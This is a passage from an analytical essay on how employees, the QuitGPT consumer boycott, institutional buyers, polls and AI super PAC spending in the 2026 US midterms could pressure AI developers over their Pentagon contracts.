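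Liguori told the BBC that her colleagues feared retaliation and felt watched. Google denies that they have reason to be afraid. Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military* quotes a Google spokesperson who pointed to "dedicated channels" for raising concerns and strict rules against retaliation. Fear could help explain why far fewer people signed in 2026 than in 2018. It may also be that more Google employees now support military work, or that many saw no point in signing once OpenAI and xAI had made similar deals.

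Microsoft employees and former employees had campaigned against the Israeli contracts for more than a year, and some occupied Smith's office in August 2025. The company fired several of the protesters. A month later, it cut off the services to Unit 8200, a decision Smith attributed to the review that followed the press investigation. The campaign may have made Microsoft more willing to take the story seriously, but the company had heard the protesters' general complaint for months without acting on it. It acted after reporters produced evidence in August that a customer had broken a specific rule.

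## What customers can achieve by leaving or switching

Customers can protest much more easily than employees because they can leave a company without risking their jobs. In early 2026 a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to stop using ChatGPT, and it soon claimed millions of participants. OpenAI kept its Pentagon contract but amended it within three days of signing. It is hard to tell how much the departing customers influenced the amendment.

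### How a boycott could change a contract

People need to know what a company has done before they can boycott it. OpenAI's customers found out easily because the company announced its deal, hours after a public quarrel over similar terms. A boycott is much harder when a contract is secret or the supplier sells little to the public. Oracle also joined the Pentagon's classified networks in May, but few people subscribe to its products.

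Customers also need an acceptable alternative. *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* (Alberto, 2026) quotes Rutger Bregman, a Dutch historian who promoted QuitGPT, as arguing that successful boycotts are narrow and easy, with a clear target and good alternatives. ChatGPT's users could switch to Claude, which did much the same work and came from the company that had just refused the Pentagon. But a rival stops being an acceptable alternative if it signs a similar contract. After the May agreements, a customer who wanted to avoid suppliers to the Pentagon's classified networks could no longer choose Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot or xAI's Grok.

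Customers can put pressure on a company only if enough of them leave. One cancellation makes no visible difference to a company with 900 million weekly users, so each customer has reason to let others do it. Habit and years of stored conversations also discourage people from switching.

Customers can influence a company by leaving only if it notices their departure and connects it with the contract. Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation* describes Alfred Stephen, a software developer in Singapore who was already frustrated with ChatGPT's coding when he learned of a political donation by OpenAI's president. He called the donation the last straw and cancelled. When a survey asked what would have kept him, he answered, "Don't support the fascist regime." Even with that answer, OpenAI would have had trouble determining how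 much politics contributed to his decision.

Finally, the losses that the company could prevent or reverse by cancelling the contract have to outweigh what it gains from the contract. Cancelling wouldn't win back customers who would never return, so a boycott works better when customers make a demand that the company can meet and promise to return once it does.

In *Raving Against the Machine*, QuitGPT's organisers described two demands to Psst.org, a nonprofit that helps tech workers disclose information. They wanted OpenAI's executives to stop donating to Trump and to the technology industry's super PACs, and they wanted the company to refuse to allow the use of AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. They would end the boycott only after OpenAI had met both demands and someone had verified it. OpenAI could therefore have cancelled its Pentagon contract and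 still faced the boycott.

### The weekend after the deal

The QuitGPT campaign began in late January, a month before the deal. Its organisers, several dozen left-leaning people in their teens and twenties, objected that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., Trump's super PAC. They also objected that the US immigration agency ICE used a résumé-screening tool powered by an OpenAI model. By mid-February they reported more than 17,000 sign-ups on their website, according to Attack of the Fanboy.

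The Pentagon deal, which OpenAI announced late on Friday 27 February, gave them a much larger audience. Lee (2026), of the app analytics firm Sensor Tower, reports in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% on Saturday. US downloads of ChatGPT fell by 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, while Claude's rose by 37% on Friday and another 51% on Saturday.

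These figures compare each day with the day before, and none is a share of users. A rise of 295% means almost four times as many people removed the app on Saturday as on Friday. If one user in 10,000 removed it on Friday, about four in 10,000 did on Saturday. Lee doesn't give the actual numbers.

The fall in downloads also looks smaller over the whole weekend. ChatGPT's downloads rose 14% on Friday, so even after two days of decline they were only about 6% below Thursday's level. Claude's downloads roughly doubled in two days (1.37 × 1.51 ≈ 2.07). The first rise came on Friday, mostly before OpenAI had announced anything, so the extra downloads that day were probably a response to Anthropic's refusal or to Trump's attack on the company.

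ChatGPT's daily users in the United States were down only 2% from the previous week. Visits to its website on Sunday were down 17%, but Lee compares that Sunday with a Monday, and many people probably use ChatGPT less at weekends. She also puts ChatGPT's mobile audience at 60 times Claude's, so Claude could grow very quickly without taking a large share of ChatGPT's users.

Other firms' estimates differ. Sensor Tower at first dated Claude's lead over ChatGPT in daily US downloads from Monday 2 March. Appfigures dated it from Saturday and estimated that Claude's downloads rose by 88% that day, not 51%, according to Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026). Parallaxa's *Claude Surges Past ChatGPT in Downloads After Anthropic's Pentagon Standoff* reports that Appfigures estimated about 149,000 US downloads of Claude and 124,000 of ChatGPT for the Monday. These dates and totals are outsiders' estimates,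 but both firms agree that Claude had never led before.

One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store also rose by 775% on Saturday, and users posted more than 5,000 of them on Monday. Reviewers can give a reason for their complaint, so OpenAI could learn more from those 5,000 reviews than from the same number of uninstalls.

### How many people took part

QuitGPT claimed 1.5 million participants by 3 March and 2.5 million soon afterwards. The larger figure included people who had cancelled a subscription, pledged to stop using ChatGPT, or shared news of the boycott on social media, according to FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026). By June the campaign claimed four million, and Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* quotes the campaign as saying it used "website signatures, share counts on social media,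 and credible app usage data" to reach that figure.

Someone who shared a post and went on using ChatGPT could therefore count the same as someone who cancelled a paid plan. A person who signed the petition and shared two posts might count three times, unless the campaign removed duplicates. TechRounder's *QuitGPT Is Turning OpenAI Into A Trust Referendum and ChatGPT Cancellation* sensibly treats the 2.5 million as actions or pledges, not people who left.

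Even if the 2.5 million were all separate people who stopped using ChatGPT, they would have been about 0.3% of its 900 million weekly users. Alberto compares this with an experiment in which Damon Centola and colleagues had groups of 20 people settle on a convention, then planted members who pushed for a different one. The groups switched once the planted members made up about a quarter, which would be 225 million of ChatGPT's weekly users.

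Alberto admits that an experiment on small groups may not fit a consumer product. A more basic problem with the comparison is that the boycotters only needed OpenAI to decide that one contract cost more than it was worth. That could take far fewer people than the quarter that might be needed to make everybody abandon ChatGPT.

### What the departures may have cost OpenAI

A ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month, or $240 a year. If all 2.5 million boycott participants had cancelled one, OpenAI would have lost $600 million a year. The Pentagon deal was worth up to $200 million, according to *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). On those figures, the boycott would have cost OpenAI far more than the contract was worth.

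The true loss was probably far smaller, because most people who use ChatGPT don't pay for it. Alberto estimates that ChatGPT had about 50 million paying subscribers, roughly 5% of its users. If the same share of participants paid, only 125,000 of them had a subscription to cancel. A campaign to cancel subscriptions may attract a larger share of paying users, but many participants had only shared a post.

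The organisers' own estimate of their effect is also modest. They told Psst.org they had directly caused more than 200,000 cancellations, while claiming 4.5 million participants. Psst.org did not verify either figure.

| Assumption | Subscriptions lost | Revenue lost in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Every claimed participant cancelled a $20 plan | 2.5 million | $600 million |
| 5% of them cancelled one | 125,000 | $30 million |
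| The organisers' estimate of cancellations is right | 200,000 | $48 million |
| The loss equals the contract's maximum value | 833,000 | $200 million |

These sums assume that everyone who cancelled would otherwise have paid for a full year. Some were about to leave anyway, and others surely came back. OpenAI also saves the computing cost of serving those who leave, so it loses less profit than revenue. It lost some advertising revenue when free users left, but ChatGPT had only just begun testing ads.

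A loss of $48 million a year would have been about a quarter of the contract's maximum value, but only about 0.2% of the $30 billion in revenue that OpenAI was aiming for in 2026, according to Alberto. A separate campaign by Scott Galloway, a marketing professor, encouraged people to cancel subscriptions to several technology companies. The campaign estimated on its website that participants had withdrawn $248 million a year. Fortune (2026) did not verify that figure, and a loss of that amount would hardly hurt companies so large. Galloway himself said that most economic strikes "don't work".

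OpenAI also stood to lose more than the contract's price by refusing it. The Pentagon had just punished Anthropic with measures that Anthropic estimated could cost it billions of dollars. If OpenAI feared even a $2 billion loss from the same treatment, more than eight million subscribers, about a sixth of its paying customers, would have had to cancel to cause a larger loss.

On the other hand, a company that depends on investors expecting growth may react to a loss of customers that barely affects its revenue. Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had failed to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and had missed revenue targets. OpenAI's finance chief warned that the company might not be able to pay for future computing contracts without faster growth. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares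 to the public, so it was a bad time for people to be posting guides to deleting its product.

### How long the switch lasted

*State of AI 2026*, a later Sensor Tower study (Huang, 2026), reports that Claude led ChatGPT in daily US downloads for only five days, from 1 to 5 March. ChatGPT has led every day since, though by much less than before. ChatGPT uninstalls took longer to subside, peaking in the week of 9 to 15 March at about three times the app's average.

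Uninstalls then fell, but not to their earlier level. Shopifreaks reports that they were 413% higher in March than a year earlier and 132% higher in April. Part of both increases must come from ChatGPT's growth over the year, since an app with more users has more people who can remove it.

ChatGPT lost market share but kept gaining users because the market was growing so fast. In March, its share of people using AI assistants on phones and the web fell below 50% for the first time. Claude's share in the United States rose from 4.4% to nearly 14% in the year to May. Yet in May, ChatGPT became the fastest app ever to reach a billion monthly users, according to Sensor Tower (2026).

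The shift had other causes besides the boycott. Alberto reports that ChatGPT's share of US mobile use had already fallen from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% in January 2026, mostly to the benefit of Gemini and Grok. In March its share of daily users among the seven leading chatbot apps fell to 38.7%, according to Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), but that was the fourth monthly fall in a row. ChatGPT's downloads rose by 8% that month.

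Claude was also improving before the dispute. In February, Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements that mocked OpenAI for putting ads in ChatGPT, and Claude climbed from 42nd place in Apple's store into the top ten. Apptopia (2026) estimates that Claude's churn rate, the share of users who stop using an app, fell from 55% in August to 36% in February, so people who arrived at the end of February joined when users were already less likely to leave.

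The best evidence on paying customers comes from Indagari, a firm that analyses card payments by about 28 million US consumers. The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) reports that the number of people paying for Claude rose by roughly 75% between January and mid-May and kept rising after the March spike. But the steepest rise in new subscribers came from late January through February, according to EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* (2026). That period includes the standoff with the Pentagon and falls almost entirely before OpenAI's deal.

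So Anthropic kept many of the customers it gained, and its refusal probably brought in some of them. In the two-firm game, those customers are the reward G for keeping a restriction that a rival drops. Nobody has worked out how much of Claude's growth came from the refusal. Customers who arrived in March also had other reasons to choose Claude, including a new feature for importing memories from another chatbot. A company with a weaker product might have gained little from the same refusal.

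Some of the people who left ChatGPT probably went to Gemini, whose US downloads also rose that weekend. Anyone who switched to Gemini to protest OpenAI's Pentagon deal was rewarding Google, which signed a classified agreement with weaker limits less than two months later.

### Whether the boycott caused the amendment

OpenAI and the Pentagon added the two sentences on domestic surveillance on Monday 2 March, after a weekend of cancellations and bad reviews. That day, Altman wrote that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday". He said the company had been trying to avoid a much worse outcome, but he thought the deal "just looked opportunistic and sloppy", as quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*.

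The organisers treat Altman's regret as proof that public pressure works. He did concede that the company had handled the announcement badly, and he probably wouldn't have said so if nobody had complained. But he regretted how rushed the deal was and how it looked, not the deal itself, and he didn't mention cancellations.

The timing of the amendment fits a response to public anger better than one to lost revenue. OpenAI could see people cancelling, but monthly subscribers who cancel have usually paid until the end of the month, so it had lost little money by Monday. QuitGPT's protest outside OpenAI's office was on Tuesday, and uninstalls peaked a week later, so neither could have caused the amendment. If lost customers had been the main reason for the amendment, OpenAI would have had more reason to offer further concessions in mid-March. But the weapons clause did not change, and the principles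 OpenAI published in July were looser than the amendment.

Lawyers, researchers and some OpenAI employees were also pressing the company that same weekend. OpenAI had negotiated the contract so quickly that it might have needed to fix the wording even if its customers had been happy. The Pentagon, which consumers could not boycott, also had to agree. It had some reason to help OpenAI because it had just lost its main supplier of classified AI.

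The amendment specifically mentions commercially purchased personal information, the gap the lawyers had found. People posting "Cancel ChatGPT" had not asked for anything so precise. So most likely, the critics who read the contract showed OpenAI what to change, and the public reaction made it do so that weekend instead of months later or never. Three days of protest achieved something real, though much less than QuitGPT wanted.

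### What happened in other boycotts

Brayden King, a sociologist, studied boycotts of American companies that national newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), he found that companies were more likely to concede when the boycott attracted more media attention and when their sales or reputation had already been declining.

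OpenAI partly fits this description. The boycott received enormous coverage, and the company was losing market share and had missed its targets. But its sales were still growing quickly, unlike those of the weakened companies that King found most likely to concede. His results also can't prove that coverage causes concessions, because journalists may write more about a boycott when they expect it to succeed. He studied only boycotts that reached the newspapers, and those that nobody noticed presumably do worse.

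If media attention matters more than lost sales, campaigners may not need millions of people to cancel, as long as the story keeps embarrassing the company. That would help explain QuitGPT's inflated count, since "2.5 million" makes an excellent headline, but the campaign will lose credibility if reporters keep having to explain what the number includes.

A boycott can also provoke a campaign to buy more. In July 2020 the chief executive of Goya Foods, which sells beans and other Latin American groceries, praised President Trump at the White House. Opponents called for a boycott, and Trump's supporters then urged people to buy more Goya. *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (Liaukonyte, Tuchman and Zhu, 2023) uses households' purchase records to compare Goya's sales before and after the controversy, in Republican and Democratic areas.

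Posts supporting the boycott outnumbered those opposing it, but Goya's sales rose by 22%, so social media was a misleading guide to the boycott's effect. Sales rose most in heavily Republican counties, by more than half, and the researchers detected no fall in heavily Democratic ones. The overall increase disappeared within three weeks.

OpenAI could have gained customers in the same way, since many Americans support the administration or want the military to have good AI. In an Ipsos poll, 56% of US consumers said they would prefer brands to stay neutral on political issues, and the same share said they would be less likely to buy from a brand whose stance they disagreed with, according to EMARKETER's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share*. But the app data show no surge towards ChatGPT like the one towards Goya. Users moved mainly towards Claude, so the boycott and the supportive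 buying favoured the same company.

Subscriptions may also make switching for political reasons last longer. Shoppers decide whether to buy Goya beans on every trip, and their old habits soon return, but someone who moved to Claude in March keeps paying until they cancel. This would help explain why Claude's gains lasted for months while Goya's lasted for weeks, although Claude's better product may explain it just as well.

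A boycott that starts slowly can also succeed if campaigners persist. Campaigners began boycotting Nestlé in 1977 over how it marketed baby formula in poor countries, and the company reached an agreement with them only in 1984. Bregman cites that boycott as a model for QuitGPT. But seven years is a long time in a market where the leading product can change every few months, and the Pentagon may renegotiate its contracts several times before the boycotters win.

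### Businesses, universities and governments as buyers

An organisation that buys AI has more power than an individual subscriber because it spends more and negotiates before signing. At the University of Edinburgh, one person inspired by QuitGPT gathered 500 signatures urging the university to cancel a contract that, according to the organisers, was worth more than $1 million a year. About 4,200 ChatGPT Plus subscribers together pay that much. The organisers did not claim the university had agreed.

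A university also has a contact at the supplier who will ask why it is leaving. It could offer to stay if the supplier accepted a condition, which individual customers can't do. However, those who want to leave have to persuade the university's purchasing committee, and probably its lawyers, that a supplier's military work is relevant to a contract for office software. Staff who rely on the product may also object.

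Businesses have been moving their spending for other reasons. By Alberto's figures, Anthropic's share of what companies spend on language models rose from 12% in 2023 to 40%, while OpenAI's fell from 50% to 27%, and most of that change happened before the boycott. Companies that build their own software around one developer's model may need months to replace the model, so they are less likely than consumers to leave because of a weekend's news.

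EMARKETER advises brands either to choose a developer that shares their values and advertise that choice, or to stay neutral and keep quiet about which model they use. It says publicity is the greater risk for many of them. This is probably good commercial advice, but a firm that switches quietly for ethical reasons puts little pressure on anyone unless it at least tells the supplier why.

Business customers can also push developers to loosen their restrictions. A developer's refusal to compromise can make its product riskier for companies with federal contracts to buy, as Anthropic's worried customers found after the Pentagon's measures.

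State and local governments already have purchasing rules for AI, but most of these concern the product they are buying. California's guidelines of March 2024, for example, tell state agencies to assess the risks of generative AI before buying it and require vendors to disclose when their products contain it. The European Union's model contractual clauses for AI, updated in March 2025, cover matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight, and public bodies can choose whether to add them to their contracts. A developer could satisfy all of these rules while selling an army a model with no restrictions.

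EU procurement law limits how far public buyers can press suppliers on ethics. The criteria for awarding a contract must be linked to what the authority is buying, which excludes criteria about a supplier's general corporate policy. A city could require a supplier never to use residents' records for surveillance, but it ordinarily could not mark down a bid because the bidder also helps the Pentagon choose targets.

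An American state that refused to buy from the Pentagon's AI suppliers would probably face a lawsuit, with the federal government arguing that the state was obstructing national defence. A similar lawsuit succeeded in *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), when the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that restricted state purchases from companies doing business with Burma. The Court found that the law interfered with sanctions Congress had set. A state could more easily defend demands about its own contract, such as advance notice before the developer weakens a usage restriction that applies to the state's data.

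Foreign governments don't have that constitutional problem, and they have their own reason to bargain, because neither OpenAI's amendment nor Anthropic's restriction stops a US agency from using AI to monitor people in other countries. The amendment protects "U.S. persons and nationals", and the restriction concerns domestic surveillance. During the boycott, Claude became the top free iPhone app in Germany, Canada and four other countries, but customers there were rewarding a promise that mostly protects Americans. A government in one of those countries could ask for a clause covering its own residents before it signs a large contract. However, US intelligence agencies have already shown some interest in who sets the limits, and the government would be asking a US company to restrict them.

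## What voters and legislators can achieve

Legislators can set rules for every developer and for the agencies that buy from them, while a customer can bargain only over its own contract. Americans elected a new Congress on 3 November 2026, eight months after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The elections were the first large test of how far voters could influence AI policy, and two rival networks of super PACs, both funded largely by people in the technology industry, spent heavily on them.

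### How a vote could reach a developer

Voters can elect legislators who regulate developers directly. A law like SB 53, California's law on safety frameworks, also binds a company's rivals, so no company gains by being the first to drop the commitment. State legislators had introduced more than 1,500 AI bills by March 2026, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Anthropic standoff reveals a larger crisis of trust over AI* (2026), though many were about protecting consumers and children.

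States can't tell the Pentagon how to use a model, so voters who care about surveillance or weapons need Congress to act. Congress can forbid an agency to do something or refuse to fund it. A ban applies whichever supplier the agency uses, and it narrows every contract that permits "any lawful use" without renegotiation.

Oversight is easier to start because it doesn't require a new law. A committee chair can hold hearings and issue subpoenas, and the president can't veto them. Senator Warren could only ask Hegseth for the Pentagon's AI contracts because her party was in the minority. A chair could subpoena them, although the administration might resist in court or show the classified parts to committee members in private.

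Voters' influence on legislators depends on legislators thinking that votes are at stake, and a vote is a clumsy way to express a view on AI because people choose a candidate for many reasons. In a hypothetical electorate of 1,000, 700 voters favour a limit on military AI, but only 14 of them would change their vote over it. If 30 of the 300 opponents would change theirs, a candidate who supports the limit loses a net 16 votes, even though 70% of voters agree with her. Campaign money can have the same effect as those 30 opponents.

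Few voters seem to put AI first. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* cites a Marquette poll in Wisconsin, where voters strongly opposed data centres but ranked the issue below the cost of living, immigration and the economy. Military uses of AI, which voters can't see from their homes, presumably rank lower still. Voters who do care about AI also have trouble knowing whom to choose. In an October poll reported in AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, few people thought either party was better at handling AI.

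Many people also don't know how the military is using AI. Mother Jones' *Killer AI is already here* (2026) reports a survey by the Institute for Global Affairs and YouGov in which only 8% of Americans had heard "a lot" about the use of AI in the war with Iran.

### Polls about the dispute itself

Several pollsters asked about the dispute while it was in the news. Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, on 25 February, the day before Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms. ITIF published the results as *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026).

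Two more surveys followed the designation in March. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) reports a survey of 1,541 registered voters from 8 to 12 March. Demand Progress' *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin’s Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026) reports a survey of 1,251 likely voters from 6 to 8 March, which Data for Progress conducted for Demand Progress, an advocacy group that campaigns against mass surveillance. All three surveys were online.

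| Poll | Question, shortened | For the company | For the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF | May companies ban uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, or must they give the military full access? | 53% | 29% |
| ITIF | Is penalising Anthropic overreach, or necessary for national security? | 47% | 29% |
| ITIF | Should the government use emergency laws to make AI companies comply? | 45% | 35% |
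| Change Research | Who decides if a company objects to a military use? | 42% (another 23% wanted a compromise) | 17% |
| Change Research | Do you side with Anthropic or with Hegseth? | 47% | 31% |
| Demand Progress | Should the government be able to compel unrestricted access for military operations? | 53% | Not published in the summary |
| Demand Progress | Should it be able to compel such access to analyse citizens' personal data? | 66% | Not published in the summary |

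In Change Research's poll, more people sided with the company than with the government on every question with figures for both. But the wording probably favoured the company. Change Research told people that Anthropic's rules were meant to prevent misuse, and that Hegseth thought companies had a duty to support national defence without conditions. Support for the government might well have been higher if the poll had included the Pentagon's claim that it wanted neither of the disputed uses. EMI Research Solutions (2026), a market research firm, also asked about the dispute and found opinion evenly divided.

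These opinions were also new. In the ITIF poll, 56% of respondents had heard little or nothing about the dispute and only 12% had heard a lot, so many were reacting to the pollster's summary.

Party loyalty strongly affected answers when pollsters named Hegseth. In the Change Research poll, Democrats sided with Anthropic by 78% to 4% and independents by 60% to 17%, while Republicans sided with Hegseth by 62% to 14%. Republicans were much less supportive of the government when pollsters asked about particular uses of AI. In the ITIF poll, 81% of Republicans wanted a human to make the final decision on any use of lethal force, the same share as among Democrats. In the Demand Progress poll, 52% of Republicans opposed forcing companies to help analyse citizens' data. A legislator looking for Republican votes would therefore do better with a limit on surveillance than with a bill to protect Anthropic.

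The Demand Progress poll also asked about Section 702, a law that permits some surveillance without a warrant and was due to expire in April. Only 12% wanted Congress to renew it unchanged, while 37% wanted it to lapse and another 37% would renew it only with restrictions on buying personal data. Anthropic was defending a similar restriction.

### Polls about military uses and about AI in general

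In the ITIF poll, 79% of all adults wanted a human to decide, but opinion was more divided on whether the United States should research or deploy AI-controlled weapons. While 49% would allow research but not deployment, 21% would deploy them, and 13% opposed even the research. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 48% opposed developing autonomous weapons for use in conflicts with other countries.

University of Maryland researchers got a stronger result with a different question. After presenting arguments on both sides, they found that 74% of respondents favoured working towards a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, down from 81% in 2024. There was almost no difference between the parties. People can support a treaty that would also bind other countries and still want such weapons if enemies have them.

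Using AI to select targets differs from letting it fire, because a person may still make that decision. In a Quinnipiac University phone poll of 1,397 adults in mid-March, a slight majority opposed the military using AI to select targets, while 36% supported it (Birnbaum, 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*). But in Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), conducted in May, a plurality supported a concrete case of military targeting, although respondents' answers to abstract questions had been more sceptical.

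Advocates tend to choose questions that nearly everyone will agree with. *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (Rocco, 2026) reports that 75% of the 2,200 adults Morning Consult surveyed from 6 to 8 March agreed that lethal decisions should involve "meaningful human judgment". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which commissioned the survey, wants such limits. The Pentagon would say that its policy already requires human judgment, so the result doesn't show whether respondents think that policy is strict enough.

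Polls about AI in general are more negative. In AP's October poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten thought it very or extremely important that the government keep AI under human control. Another October poll, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, found that 57% thought AI was bad for society. But people who give these answers may be worried about jobs, electricity bills or human extinction, and may have no view on who should write the Pentagon's contracts.

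### Two networks and their money

Leading the Future started in August 2025 and wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, each gave it $25 million. Public First, which wants stricter rules, followed a few months later. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reports that two former members of Congress founded it, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson. Carson is also president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and the lawyer who tested OpenAI's contract for loopholes.

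Bloomberg reported, in an article carried by NDTV Profit, that Public First spent more than $63 million and that 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two of its races still undecided when the article was published.

Together these totals come to at least $117 million, whereas Stan cites a tracker that counts $79 million from AI super PACs. The tracker covers only House and Senate seats, while the networks' own totals probably include state races and general campaigning. For example, Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on the race for governor of Florida. Public First reported the $63 million figure itself.

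The largest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, his state's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent about $8 million to defeat him in a Democratic primary for Congress in June, and Public First spent about $15 million to help him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million, based on federal filings. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

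Leading the Future therefore defeated a prominent opponent without getting a friendlier member of Congress. Other legislators may still have learned that writing an AI law can bring $8 million of hostile advertising, and that an ally who spends nearly twice as much may not save them. If some of them quietly drop their own bills as a result, the spending will have influenced legislation in a way that election results don't show.

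The race also hurt Leading the Future. Brockman abandoned a plan to give another $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected, according to NDTV Profit. The employees' objections are a better documented cause than pressure from QuitGPT, which had demanded that OpenAI's executives stop giving to such groups. Ron Conway, Leading the Future's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he wouldn't give again.

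Both networks then largely avoided close contests. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The main exception was the Senate race in South Carolina, where Republican Darline Graham lost to Democrat Annie Andrews in a state Trump won by 18 points in 2024.

Reported figures for the industry's support for Graham range from over $2 million to $4.8 million. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* combines the spending of two super PACs linked to Leading the Future. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* gives "over $2 million", which covers only one of them, American Mission. NDTV Profit gives "more than $4.1 million", which is consistent with the higher total and may be an earlier count.

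Andrews called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline". The industry's support probably made that label easier to believe, but Graham was also a Republican in a terrible year for Republicans, so it's hard to say whether the money lost her any votes.

### Why win rates say little about influence

Leading the Future won 85% of its races and Public First 59%, but Leading the Future mostly chose candidates who were going to win anyway. If a group backs 48 candidates who each have a 90% chance of winning without its help, it should expect about 43 to win even if its money has no effect, which is two more than the 41 who won with Leading the Future's backing.

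Counting wins also leaves out how much was spent on each race. White's *Election results*, the tracker that Stan cites, shows that AI and crypto super PACs together got the result they wanted in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats, or 91%. But only 72% of their primary money was on the winning side, because they lost some of the most expensive contests.

To measure the effect of the money, we would have to know how each race would have gone without it. Even then, we would only know how it affected who got elected, while donors care about what the winners do. Some winners have already disappointed their donors. Byron Donalds, whom Leading the Future backed for governor of Florida, came out in favour of state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, one of its main beneficiaries in Congress, called for "federal guardrails".

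But a donor can still benefit from backing a candidate who would have won anyway. A new member of Congress is likely to take a call from a group that spent half a million dollars on her campaign, and a few friendly members can help delay or weaken a bill. This is probably why Leading the Future spent so much on safe seats, and its win rate doesn't show whether that spending will gain it influence in Congress.

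### What the voters were voting on

AI mattered to many voters. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds said it would do society more harm than good. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23% called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Other reports of the same poll say the question covered AI as well as data centres, so some of that 56% may have been thinking of AI more broadly.

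A major factor in an election doesn't necessarily decide it. Voters were more worried about the economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) similarly reports from its own exit poll that data centres weren't the most important issue.

The clearest votes were on local measures to restrict data centres. Voters approved 40 of 41, according to a Ballotpedia and CNBC count cited by the Free Press Journal. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), from the Cato Institute, a think tank wary of regulation, points out that 21 of these measures were in Ohio and that they ranged from bans to zoning rules. That is a good reason not to treat the approvals as 40 separate judgements on AI.

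People's reasons for opposing data centres have little to do with the Pentagon. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports on an August survey that asked 1,000 adults to explain their opposition in their own words. About 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% their utility bills, while 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and the companies behind it. The survey also found that opponents were more likely to vote Democratic, even after allowing for party and ideology. That fits the article's claim that the issue helped Democrats, but people who had already decided to vote Democratic may also have adopted the party's line on data centres.

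Some voters never heard that the election could affect AI policy. Gold noticed that one of Leading the Future's first advertisements, for a Texas Republican named Chris Gober, praised him for "promoting American technology investment" and didn't mention AI directly. Anyone who voted for Gober because of that advertisement didn't knowingly vote for light regulation.

Legislators will still claim a mandate. Greg Casar, who chairs the House progressive caucus, said that the new majority must protect "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). The winners whom Public First backed made more specific promises, but on other subjects. Valerie Foushee of North Carolina promised to regulate chatbots and demand transparency, and Celeste Maloy of Utah has a bill on testing AI systems for nuclear-related risks. Two others, Scott Wiener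 of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, wrote state AI laws.

These members may well vote to limit military AI. The polls suggest that most voters wouldn't mind, but not that they are demanding it. The election gave members much stronger reasons to act on data centres, and busy legislators will probably start there.

### Bills to limit the Pentagon or protect its suppliers

The first attempt in Congress to address this issue came in March 2026, when Sam Liccardo, a Democratic representative from California, proposed an amendment to the Defense Production Act, the law that Hegseth had threatened to use against Anthropic. The amendment would have barred federal agencies from retaliating against technology firms that try to reduce risks to Americans by limiting how their products are used. It failed along party lines, according to Newsmax's *Sen. Slotkin Introduces Bill Limiting Pentagon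 AI Use* (2026).

Liccardo's amendment would have helped a company in Anthropic's position but left the Pentagon free to do the same things with another supplier's model. The company might also have had to prove that an agency was retaliating rather than just choosing a product that suited it better. Two courts have already disagreed about the Pentagon's motives towards Anthropic.

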